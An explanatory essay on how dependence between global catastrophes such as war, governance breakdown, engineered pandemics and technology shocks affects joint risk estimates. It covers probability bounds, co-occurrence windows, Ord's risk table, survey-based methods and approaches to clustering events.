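# Setting dependence between catastrophic events when joint historical data are missing

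## Why separate probabilities do not determine joint risk

Two events are dependent when learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. Forecasters give separate probabilities to global catastrophes such as great-power war and engineered pandemics, but many of the worst futures contain several such events. The probability of a combination can't be calculated from the separate probabilities without knowing how the events depend on each other. Two models can agree on the probability of each event and still differ by a factor of more than eighty on the probability that all of them happen.

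Risk analysts have tended to settle the distribution of each quantity first and then give far less attention to the dependence between quantities, according to Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for the American engineering laboratory Sandia. They list the idea that dependence can simply be ignored among the field's "pernicious myths". Two decades later, Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, still finds dependence harder to justify than the single distributions, which are often poorly justified too. Economists have the same problem despite their long data series. According to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), research has moved much further on the extreme risks of single variables than on their joint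 distribution, and an analyst who wants a joint forecast has to combine separate forecasts by assuming how the variables are related.

### The basic terms, and an example

The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken alone, within a stated period, whatever else happens. The joint probability of two events is the probability that both occur within that period. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B among those futures in which A occurs. One rule connects all three:

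P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

This example uses four possible events over the next fifty years, with marginal probabilities invented for illustration: great-power war (0.20), breakdown of international governance (0.20), engineered pandemic (0.10) and disruptive technology shock (0.30).

Suppose that, out of a thousand equally likely futures, war occurs in 200 and governance breaks down in 200. If 40 futures contain both, governance breaks down in 20% of the war futures, the same as its overall rate. Learning that a war had occurred would not change the estimated probability of governance breakdown, so the two events are independent, and their joint probability, 0.04, equals the product of their marginal probabilities. If 100 futures contain both, governance breaks down in half of the war futures. The events are then dependent and their joint probability is 0.10, although both marginal probabilities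 are still 0.20.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines dependence in terms of belief. Two quantities are independent for a person if learning about one would not change their view of the other, and dependent otherwise. Two experts with different knowledge can therefore disagree about whether war and governance breakdown are dependent at all, and without a long record of cases they have no quick way to resolve the disagreement.

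Lift is a convenient measure of the dependence between two events. It is the joint probability divided by the product of the marginals, which in the dependent case above is 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5. Learning that one event has occurred multiplies the probability of the other by the lift, here from 0.20 to 0.50. This factor is the same whichever event is known to have occurred, so lift does not indicate whether either event causes the other, or which one does. A lift of 1 means the events are independent, and a lift below 1 means they occur together less often than they would if they were independent.

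Where joint data exist, lifts above 1 are easy to find. *Dependence of drivers affects risks associated with compound events* (2017) finds that hot summers and dry summers coincide much more often than their separate frequencies would imply if they were independent. Climate scientists can check this because they have records of many summers.

Two events cannot coincide more often than the rarer one happens, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger marginal. This limit is 5 for war and governance breakdown, and about 3.3 for war and a technology shock. The marginals also limit the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed by scoring each event 1 if it happens and 0 if not. For war and pandemic, it can range only from about −0.17 to 0.67. Ferson and colleagues give a similar example with marginals of 0.29 and 0.22, where the possible range is −0.339 to 0.831. Using a correlation of −1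 in the formula would give a joint probability of −0.124, which is impossible.

### From independence to the bounds

Suppose first that all four events are independent. The probability that none of them happens is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.403, so the probability that at least one happens is about 0.597. The probability that all four happen is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830. These figures are the independent baseline, but the example gives no evidence that the events are independent.

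When nothing is known about the dependence between two events with separate probabilities p and q, the probability that both occur must still lie between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). George Boole worked out part of this result in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that these bounds are the best possible without information about dependence.

Two events with probabilities p and q cannot occur together more often than either occurs alone, so the upper limit on their joint probability is the smaller of p and q. The lower limit follows from the probability that at least one event occurs, which is p + q minus the joint probability, because p + q counts the futures with both events twice. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the joint probability must be at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. Events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, for example, must occur together with a probability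 of at least 0.5. Catastrophes are unlikely enough that p + q is below 1, so the lower limit is zero. The joint probability of war and governance breakdown could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

The same reasoning extends to any number of events. The probability that at least one occurs is at least the largest marginal and at most the sum of the marginals (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1), which here gives a range of 0.30 to 0.80. The probability that all n occur is at least the sum of the marginals minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest marginal, which here gives a range of 0 to 0.10.

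Both ends of these ranges are possible. In a fully nested arrangement, every future with a pandemic also has a war, war and governance breakdown always occur together, and both occur only in futures with a technology shock. In an exclusive arrangement, no two events occur in the same future.

| Number of events in fifty years | Independent | Fully nested | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
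| One | 0.419 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.153 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 0.023 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Four | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected number | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Nobody would defend either extreme as a description of the world. They do show how lopsided the baseline is. Independence puts the chance of all four at 0.0012 in a range that reaches 0.10, so the error can be enormous in one direction and tiny in the other. Rarer events make this worse. Ferson and colleagues take marginals of 0.001 and 0.002: the joint probability may be anything up to 0.001, which is five hundred times the value under independence, while the probability of at least one event stays between 0.002 and 0.003 whatever the dependence. For very rare events, then, a forecaster who cares only whether something happens can nearly forget about dependence. A forecaster who cares about combinations cannot. (Further judgements, even a bare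 statement that a link is positive, narrow the ranges, and a later section takes them up.)

### When dependence changes the risk

The bottom row of the table is the same in every column because dependence does not change the expected number of events. If each event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, its expected value is its marginal probability. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the events are dependent, so the expected total is always 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Clustering changes only how those events are distributed across possible futures, with more of them occurring together in some and fewer occurring in the rest.

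If each event does a fixed amount of damage and the damages simply add up, dependence between the events has no effect on expected harm. It can still change the chance of simultaneous severe losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of civilisational failure, distinguishes the probability of a particular catastrophe from the expected loss. An argument about one does not carry over to the other.

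Catastrophic events that occur together probably do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. PreventionWeb's disaster-risk reference page *Compound risk* follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in defining compound risk by impacts greater than the sum of the individual events, with response and recovery made harder. If harm grows with the square of the number of events, so that two do four times the damage of one and four do sixteen times, expected harm is 1.26 units under independence, 2.6 in the nested arrangement and 0.8 in the exclusive one. The square is an arbitrary choice, but the three columns would rank in the same order under any rule in which each further event does more damage than the last.

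Events can also do less harm together than the sum of the harm each would do alone. For example, a war cannot ruin an economy that a pandemic has already ruined. If the first event did all the possible damage, only the probability of at least one event would matter, and clustering would lower it, from 0.597 under independence to 0.30 in the nested arrangement. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes the same reversal for automated systems that carry out a task in several steps. Positive dependence between failures helps when a single failed step spoils the run, because more of the failures occur in runs that were already spoiled. It hurts when two components back each other up and damage occurs only if both fail. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if they are independent.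 If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, nine of the ten add no protection.

Catastrophes resemble the backup case when one would destroy something needed to recover from another. Working international institutions help states contain a pandemic and end a war. If governance breaks down as well, some of that help is lost, and a model that estimates the damage from each event as though the rest of the world could still help will understate the damage.

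### The co-occurrence window

So far, we have counted two events as happening together if both occur at some point in the same fifty years. Under that definition, a war in year 3 and a pandemic in year 48 are a joint occurrence, even though the world might have recovered from the war long before the pandemic began. The length of time within which two events count as happening together is called the co-occurrence window, and the joint probability is very sensitive to it.

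Suppose that war and governance breakdown are independent, that each happens at most once, and that each is equally likely to start at any time in the fifty years. The probability that both occur in that period is 0.04. Two random dates in fifty years fall less than ten years apart 36% of the time, so the probability that both events occur and start within ten years of each other is 0.0144. The probability that they start within one year of each other is 0.0016. These figures differ only because each uses a different definition of "together".

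Lift also depends on the length of the window. Suppose the marginals are still 0.20 and the fifty-year joint probability is 0.04, so the lift over fifty years is exactly 1. Suppose also that whenever both events happen, they happen in the same calendar year. In any given year each event has probability 0.004, so independence would put the joint probability for that year at 0.000016. The actual figure is 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008, which gives a lift of 50. Events that are independent over fifty years can therefore be strongly dependent within a single year. Dependence can also show up only in the longer window. If a war undermines institutions that then take twenty years to fail, the war and the failure will usually fall within the same fifty-year window, but not within the same five-year window.

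The right window depends on the purpose. If the concern is that a second catastrophe will strike before the world has recovered from the first, the window should roughly match the recovery time, which is itself a guess. A rule that counts only events starting within two years of each other can also miss long events that overlap. For example, it would not count a war from year 10 to year 16 and a pandemic in year 15 as a pair. Unless a passage names another window, the example here uses the full fifty years, so a lift of 2.5 means a lift of 2.5 over fifty years.

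### Fifteen numbers, and almost no data

Four events that each either happen or don't have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations of outcomes. A complete model gives each combination a probability. The probabilities must sum to 1, so setting fifteen of them determines the last. A model of n events requires setting 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is 1,023 for ten events and over a million for twenty.

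The marginals provide four of the fifteen numbers. Of the other eleven, six concern pairs, four concern triples and one concerns all four events together. Many models stop at the pairs, but the pair probabilities do not determine the triple probabilities. For example, war, governance breakdown and pandemic could be pairwise independent, with a probability of 0.04 for war and governance breakdown together and 0.02 for each of them together with a pandemic. If the three were fully independent, all would happen with probability 0.004. With the same pair probabilities, that figure could also be 0.02, if governance breaks down in every future that has both a war and a pandemic, or 0, if it never does in those futures. An analyst who checked each pair separately would not detect the dependence in either of these last two cases.

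The lack of any historical example of all four events in one fifty-year period is very weak evidence for choosing between a joint probability of 0.0012, as under independence, and the ceiling of 0.10. The past two centuries contain only four separate fifty-year periods. If the probability were 0.0012, one would expect to wait more than 40,000 years for an example. If it were 0.10, four periods would still pass without an example about 66% of the time. The record is even less informative than these figures suggest, because nobody could have engineered a pandemic for most of those two hundred years, and most of the institutions that might break down are less than two hundred years old.

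Some philosophers see a deeper problem, which is that only survivors can read the historical record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) give the example of a catastrophe that had a 50% chance of striking during some past period and that humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving. Of a hundred such worlds, fifty escape the catastrophe and fifty suffer it, but only five of those fifty still have observers. The catastrophe therefore appears in the past of only five of the fifty-five worlds with observers, or about 9%, and its true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical frequencies deserve no confidence for events certain to extinguish humanity.

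Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias the estimate. Among worlds that have survived for a long time, the true rate of dangerous events tends to be higher than the observed rate. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel. He compares this to a man who flips a coin many times to learn its bias while his dog, which sometimes barks at heads, stays silent. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the coin.

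Thomas replies that what matters is the evidence observers have, which includes their own survival. This is persuasive for natural hazards with a long geological record, but the cancellation needs such a record, and Thomas grants that there is little evidence about novel kinds of catastrophe. Modellers of engineered pandemics and governance breakdown face this lack of evidence whichever side is right. The joint outcomes that matter most have never been recorded, and their absence from a short record cannot determine their probability.

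The numbers therefore usually come from experts. Werner and colleagues regard structured expert judgement as the only sensible option where relevant joint data are missing or too costly to collect. But experts cannot easily specify the whole distribution. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) explains that for continuous quantities, such as the size of two losses, many joint distributions fit whatever an expert says, and asking for more detail raises the risk of answers that fit no distribution. Yes-or-no events require only a finite set of probabilities, fifteen in the example, but few people have a considered view on the probability of war, pandemic and technology shock without governance breakdown.

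### What the modeller has to choose

Neither records nor experts provide the full list, so a modeller has to generate most of it from a few assumptions, which requires three choices.

One choice is which events to link. Leaving a pair unlinked means assuming the two events are independent, and that assumption needs a reason as much as any link does.

Joint risk also depends on how the events are linked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates two mechanisms that can look alike from outside. In a causal chain, infrastructure disruption may impair communication, which then weakens coordination. With a shared cause, several systems may rely on the same infrastructure and fail at once without any of them causing the others to fail. The two mechanisms can give the same joint probability for a pair of events but different probabilities for three events occurring together, and they call for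 different remedies.

The modeller still has to set the strength of each link, but can do so without changing the marginal distributions. Iskandar explains, for a general risk model, that assumptions about dependence only redistribute probability among combinations of outcomes. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence understated the range of plausible outcomes.

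The strength and form of dependence are separate decisions, but a number for strength has no fixed meaning until the form is chosen. Ferson and colleagues take two events with marginal probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 and set the correlation at 0.2. The joint probability is 0.101 if 0.2 is the ordinary correlation between the events, but 0.0695 if it is the parameter of a Frank copula. (A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution.) Under independence, the joint probability would be 0.064. An expert who says "about 0.2" may therefore mean that the joint probability is nearly 1.6 times the independent value, or less than 1.1 times.

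## What published estimates of global catastrophe assume about dependence

Most published estimates of global catastrophe take one hazard at a time, so dependence matters only when someone combines the estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known total in *The Precipice* (2020), where he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia.

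### Ord's 1 in 6

Ord gives separate probabilities for eleven causes, and Aird (2020) reproduces most of them in a public database of existential-risk estimates. His largest is about 1 in 10, for unaligned AI. He gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks about 1 in 30 each, and other human-made risks, including nanotechnology, about 1 in 50 together. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions at about 1 in 10,000 each. Asteroids (1 in a million) and exploding stars (1 in a billion) hardly affect the total.

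If the eleven risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × ..., or about 0.822, so the total risk is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6. If no two of them can happen in the same future, the total is their sum, 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3. If they overlap completely, so that the smaller risks occur only in futures where the unaligned AI catastrophe also occurs, the total equals the largest entry, 10%. Ord's rounded figure fits independence, but it fits a modest overlap just as well, so we can't tell from it which he assumed.

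The range is narrow because one entry is large and the other ten sum to only 9.0%. Dependence can therefore change the total by at most a factor of 1.9. If the same sum were split equally among eleven risks, each would be 1.7%, and their total could be anywhere from 1.7% to 19.0%.

Dependence therefore matters more for readers who reject Ord's figure for AI. James Fodor, a critic of the book, put one pathway to AI catastrophe at 0.05%, according to Aird. Replacing Ord's 10% with that figure gives possible totals from 3.3% to 9.0%, a factor of 2.7. Even so, errors in the individual estimates probably matter more than dependence. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the risks are independent, tripling only his 10% for AI gives a total of 36%, and dividing it by three gives 12%.

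Dependence has a much larger effect on the value of removing one risk:

| Arrangement | Total risk | Without unaligned AI | Without engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.8% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| Complete overlap | 10.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Mutually exclusive | 19.0% | 9.0% | 15.7% |

Eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would lower the total risk of catastrophe by 3.3 percentage points if the risks are mutually exclusive and by 2.8 points if they are independent. If the risks overlap completely, it would not lower the total at all, because AI would cause a catastrophe in every future where a pandemic would have.

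Ord's appendix on combining risks shows that, even when risks are independent, the benefit of eliminating one depends on the size of the others. Suppose that humanity faces a 1% risk and then, if it survives, a 99% risk. Eliminating the first raises the chance of survival from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. If the second risk did not exist, the gain would be a full percentage point. The effect is slight when all the risks are small. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote as an exercise in finding fault with one of the book's chapters, calls Ord's mathematics of combining risks very solid. The critics doubt the inputs, because they know of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

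It is less clear what the entries mean. Each could be the probability that its cause is the one that destroys humanity's potential. Since that can happen only once, the causes would be mutually exclusive and the correct total would be 19.0%. Alternatively, each entry could be the probability of its cause given that none of the causes above it in the list happened. The chance of survival is then the product of the chances of escaping each cause, given escape from all those above it. This is the same multiplication as under independence, but it is exact however dependent the causes are. Readers can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether a modeller assumed independence or thought carefully about conditional probabilities.

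A table of this kind also has no row for disasters that stop short of destroying humanity's potential but leave people less able to cope with the next threat. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord guessed that the century's existential risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower if climate change were not an issue, partly because international tensions would ease. Ord's wording is slightly ambiguous about the unit, and percentage points is Aird's reading. The direct risk from climate change in Ord's table is only 0.1%, so most of its contribution may be included in the rows for other causes, where a reader can't separate it out.

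### Which methods can represent interaction

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter first published in 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They observe that most studies treat nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as distinct threats. They argue that actual global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage, and a failure to take adequate steps against it. The methods used to make the estimates differ in how much of this combination they can represent.

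| Method | How interaction can enter | Existential hazards covered by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Multiplied steps, or an assumption of independence | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | "And" and "or" gates | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | A conditional probability for every combination of causes | None |
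| Adapted large-scale models | Inside the system already modelled | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| Individual opinions and surveys | In the respondent's head | AI, nuclear war, climate, asteroids, total risk |

A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. Where two failures must both occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent or the second probability is conditional on the first failure. A Bayesian network makes the conditions explicit. If the probability of an engineered pandemic depends on whether there has been a great-power war and whether governance has broken down, the modeller has to supply four probabilities, one for each combination.

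Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and for handling uncertainty, and they cite engineering research in which networks coped far better with dependencies and common causes. But they found nobody who had used one to estimate existential risk directly. The likely reason is the work involved, since the assessor has to supply every conditional probability, and where evidence is sparse the answer may depend heavily on the starting guesses. (A network that does link global risks to one another, built on expert surveys for the World Economic Forum, comes up in a later section.)

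Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. A person who gives a single figure for total risk may well have allowed for interactions between events, but nobody else can check how.

One survey shows how little can be inferred about dependence from such figures. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and the median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Aird's database lists medians from the same survey for seven causes: AI, nanotechnology weapons, nanotechnology accidents, engineered pandemics, natural pandemics, nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. These add up to 13.6%. The probability of extinction from at least one of these causes can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, however the causes depend on each other, so something else must explain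 the difference. Respondents may have had other causes in mind. Medians from separate questions also need not be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities should be. Beard and colleagues describe this problem for estimates that multiply one group median by another.

### Chains of conditions

Estimates of a single unprecedented catastrophe often break it into steps. Beard and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman estimated the probability that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. This method works even if the events are dependent, provided each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. That condition is hard to meet. An estimate of how often leaders authorise nuclear use in a typical crisis, for example, would be wrong for a crisis that has already escalated three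 times.

Estimates with the correct structure can still disagree. Two estimates of the risk from experiments that make influenza more transmissible used the same chain of events, a laboratory infection followed by a biosecurity failure, but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Dependence also matters when the probabilities in the chain are uncertain. Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying all the low ends of the ranges together, and likewise all the high ends, because several outliers will coincide less often than any one of them occurs. That is true if the errors are independent, but if one mistaken belief pushes every estimate in the same direction, the outliers will occur together and the wide range this method produces will be about right.

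Dependence became the central dispute over Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, which borrows a method from Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord. *Dissolving AI Risk* uses Joseph Carlsmith's six conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that people have an incentive to deploy dangerous systems and that nobody manages to stop such a system once it seeks power. Survey respondents had given a probability for each condition. The method picks one respondent's answer at random for each condition and multiplies them, so one estimate might combine Alice's first answer with Bob's second, Carol's third and so on. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible risks instead of a single figure.

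Readers objected that someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about all of them, and that mixing different people's answers removes this correlation. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a probability of 0.1 and a pessimist gives each 0.9. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. Mixing their answers gives four equally likely products, 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.25.

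The essay's author called this the strongest objection to the method and agreed that any critical flaw was probably there. However, the correlations in the survey seemed modest and fell mostly within the step about how hard AI is to align. One commenter proposed testing the effect by multiplying each person's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic estimates. This raised the mean from about 9.6% to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to high answers, from 1.6% to about 2.3%. The author concluded that the independence assumption might be lowering the result by about half, which was not obviously small enough to ignore or large enough to invalidate the method.

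The rise in the geometric mean suggests that correlation can't be the whole explanation. With complete data, mixing answers between people leaves the geometric mean of the products unchanged, as in the example above, where it is 0.09 both ways. The author noted that some answers were missing and that the two calculations would not have matched exactly even without correlation. Part of the gap between 9.6% and 17.3% may therefore come from who skipped which question.

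The same commenter asked whether the correlation should be kept, which is the most important question here. Pessimists may rate every step as likely because they are gloomy, or because they expect AI to be far more powerful than others do, which would make every step likelier. The survey responses look the same either way. Mixing the answers removes a bias if the cause is gloom, but it removes information about the world if the cause is a different view of AI's power.

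### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Simulations can represent interaction between events without anyone having to estimate a joint probability, because one event can change the conditions for the next. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In every active year, a civilisation gains some technology and uses up some of its resources. It collapses if the resources run out, or if a random draw for that year falls below a fixed hazard rate of between 0 and 0.005, depending on the scenario. It then lies dormant, in some scenarios for around a century, before restarting with a fraction of its original resources.

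A single hazard rate covers all outside threats, from AI misalignment to interstellar conflict, so the simulation can't show two of them coinciding. The yearly draws are independent of each other and of the state of the civilisation, so a society about to exhaust its resources is no more likely to suffer a shock than a rich one. Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces some of the results. In the "Transhumanism" scenario, resources never come close to running out and the hazard rate is 0.0005, which implies a 61% chance of a thousand years without a shock. About two-thirds of the runs avoided collapse, which is within the random variation expected from 200 runs.

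The type of government introduces dependence by setting several parameters together. Under one-person rule, for example, a civilisation keeps 50–70% of its technology through a collapse, lies dormant for 40–60 years and restarts with 10–20% of its resources. Within each scenario, the runs vary the starting resources, the depletion rate and three recovery parameters around their baseline values. The paper gives each of the five its own distribution and states no correlation between them, so a run with unusually fast depletion appears no more likely to have an unusually poor recovery. The hazard rate stays fixed, which Blanco and colleagues say makes it easier to tell collapses due to internal fragility from those due to outside shocks.

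A collapse also changes the timing of the next one. In the scenario called "Big Brother is Watching", the original resources would last about 333 years, but a society that restarts after a collapse has enough resources for only 50. An outside shock that causes a collapse therefore brings the next resource crisis much closer. It also delays that crisis, because the society consumes nothing during its 40 years of dormancy and can't run out of resources in that time.

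Blanco and colleagues tested most scenarios by changing one parameter at a time, and found that the depletion rate and the share of resources recovered usually mattered most. These tests don't show what happens when depletion is fast and recovery is poor at the same time. In the one scenario where they varied both together, that combination produced up to eight collapses in the thousand years, compared with about two at the baseline values. They acknowledge that the recovery parameters are assumed, not observed. The simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly real catastrophes are linked, but it shows that varying two parameters separately can miss the worst combinations.

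### Independence as a default

Independence has merits as a starting point. It requires only the marginal probabilities, whereas a complete joint model of Ord's eleven risks would require setting 2,047 probabilities. Any reader can repeat the calculation with different inputs. Adding dependence also lets a modeller bias the result in a preferred direction, and separate guesses for all 55 pairs of risks are harder to audit than one crude assumption.

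The objection to assuming independence is that catastrophes are probably not independent, for two main reasons. They have causes in common, such as international rivalry, which could encourage both a war and a race to build dangerous weapons. A catastrophe also weakens the capacity to respond to others. *A critique of The Precipice* gives the example of a nuclear exchange that does not end humanity but leaves it more vulnerable to other risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* analyses prevention and recovery separately but warns that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. Safeguards can also depend on one another. *What are the odds?* (2025) objects to a model with four layers of protection because, if some layers exist only while others do, there might really be two.

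Assuming independence is not a neutral choice, because it can overstate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs and understate the chance that several occur together. For at least one of Ord's risks, it gives a 17.8% chance, near the pessimistic end of the range from 10.0% to 19.0%. For several events together, it can be far too optimistic, as the four-event example showed.

The effect of weakened response capacity depends on what the marginal probabilities already include. Suppose the probability of a great-power war is 0.20, and an analyst puts the probability of an engineered pandemic at 0.10 while imagining a world without such a war. After a war, the pandemic's probability would really be 0.25. The chance of at least one of the two events is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, which is also what the analyst would get by assuming independence. But the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05,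 2.5 times the 0.02 that independence gives, and the true marginal probability of the pandemic is 0.13. When estimates are conditional in this way, independence is a tolerable default for final catastrophes, where only the first one counts, but a poor one for catastrophes that people survive.

One catastrophe can prevent another, although discussions of dependence usually concentrate on events that make each other worse. Extinction is the extreme case, because it prevents all later catastrophes. A war that wrecked laboratories and chip factories might also make a disruptive technology shock less likely. If the overall probabilities were 0.20 for war and 0.30 for the shock, and war halved the probability of the shock, the two would occur together with probability 0.03 instead of 0.06. With the overall probabilities unchanged, the probability of at least one would rise from 0.44 to 0.47, because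 more of the technology shocks would occur in futures without a war.

A model that covers a limited period can treat a delayed event as a prevented one. For example, if a war delays a technology shock from year 40 to year 60, a model with a fifty-year window will leave out the shock, and the estimated lift will be too low for the century as a whole.

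## Deciding which events belong in the same cluster

A modeller who stops assuming that events are independent has to choose which ones to link. A cluster is a set of events that a model treats as more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Putting war and an engineered pandemic in one cluster therefore means that anyone who learned of the war should raise their estimate of the pandemic's probability.

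### Good and bad reasons for a link

Two events can be grouped in the same cluster if they share a cause or if one could lead to the other. For example, a severe solar storm could disable satellites in one country and bring down the government of another. An occurrence that directly triggers several events is called a common shock.

In a causal chain, a great-power war could wreck the institutions that manage relations between states, or tempt the losing side to release a pathogen.

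Two dangers can be linked because the same safeguard limits both. For example, one international agency might inspect both laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and companies developing a hazardous technology. The two dangers may have quite different causes, but both grow if the agency loses its funding. Separate inspectorates would weaken this link but would not protect against a solar storm.

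Events may also share a common factor, an unobserved condition that raises the probability of several of them at once. A decade of bitter rivalry between great powers could do this without directly setting off any of them.

Clustering events by subject can group unrelated events and separate related ones. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) sorts 33 risks under five headings: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. A model that used these headings as clusters would put volcanic eruptions and solar storms together, since both fall under the environmental risk of natural disasters unrelated to weather, yet learning of an eruption shouldn't change anyone's estimate for a solar storm. The model would also separate misinformation, a technological risk, from polarisation, a societal one, although the report describes misinformation as amplifying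 social divisions.

Two events also don't belong in the same cluster just because they would do more harm together. An eruption during a war might be far worse than the two disasters at separate times, but that doesn't affect how often they coincide.

### Stresses, triggers and crises

Research on "polycrisis", meaning several causally entangled crises, has terms for these mechanisms. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) explain a global crisis as the result of slow-moving stresses combined with one or more fast-moving triggers. Stresses build up over years and weaken whatever keeps a system stable. A trigger then pushes the system out of its usual state into a volatile and harmful one. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the stresses included opaque securities tied to overvalued housing, and the trigger was the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

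Lawrence and colleagues identify three pathways by which crises in different systems can coincide. Common stresses affect several systems at once, as when an ageing population strains both health care and the economy. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off or worsens a crisis in another. In a feedback, the effects run in both directions, as when an epidemic overwhelms hospitals and overwhelmed hospitals let the epidemic spread. They also allow for common triggers, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which disrupted energy and food supplies together. Their framework has no separate pathway for a shared safeguard, although the slow decay of one could count as a common stress.

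A modeller can use these terms to describe a link, but not to judge whether it is strong enough to matter. The terms allow so many kinds of interaction that an ingenious analyst could connect almost any two global systems.

Critics of the concept have called it a buzzword, and researchers who use it disagree about what it means. Mark et al. (2025) think the disagreements probably persist because such a complex concept is hard to define unambiguously. Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025), in *More than a buzzword?*, defend the term but want research on it to examine power and history as well as feedbacks. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) quotes their warning that casual use could turn it into a "catch-all cliché". According to a summary from KTH, a Swedish technical university, the interpretations differ about causes. This is the most serious criticism for clustering, because modellers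 who disagree about the causes will draw different clusters.

Some evidence also contradicts the popular idea that crises increasingly coincide. The KTH summary draws on a database of six types of shock in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, in which shocks coincided more and more until around 2000. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) reports that co-occurrence then levelled off or fell in every region, though the KTH summary has it still rising in Asia. The data cover national shocks and stop before the Covid-19 pandemic, so they can't settle whether global crises are coinciding more often.

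In the same database, climate, conflict and technological shocks were an especially frequent combination. But common types of shock will often coincide even if they are independent, so a modeller would need to know the combination's lift, not just its raw count, before putting them in the same cluster.

### A stressed period and a test of membership

Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that the next fifty years include a period of severe international stress. The four events in the example have these probabilities, again invented for illustration:

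| Event | With a stressed period | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Governance breakdown | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Technology shock | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The last column is the weighted average of the other two, so the marginal probabilities are the same as before. Assume that the events are independent of each other once we know whether there is a stressed period. The probability of all four is then

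0.25 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6) + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.00945

This is nearly eight times the 0.0012 under full independence. The probability that none of them happens is 0.25 × 0.075 + 0.75 × 0.6156, or about 0.480, so the probability of at least one falls from 0.597 to 0.520.

About 99% of the futures with all four catastrophes include a stressed period, compared with only 45% of the futures with at least one. A policy that prevented the stress would therefore reduce the chance of all four occurring by a much larger proportion than the chance of at least one.

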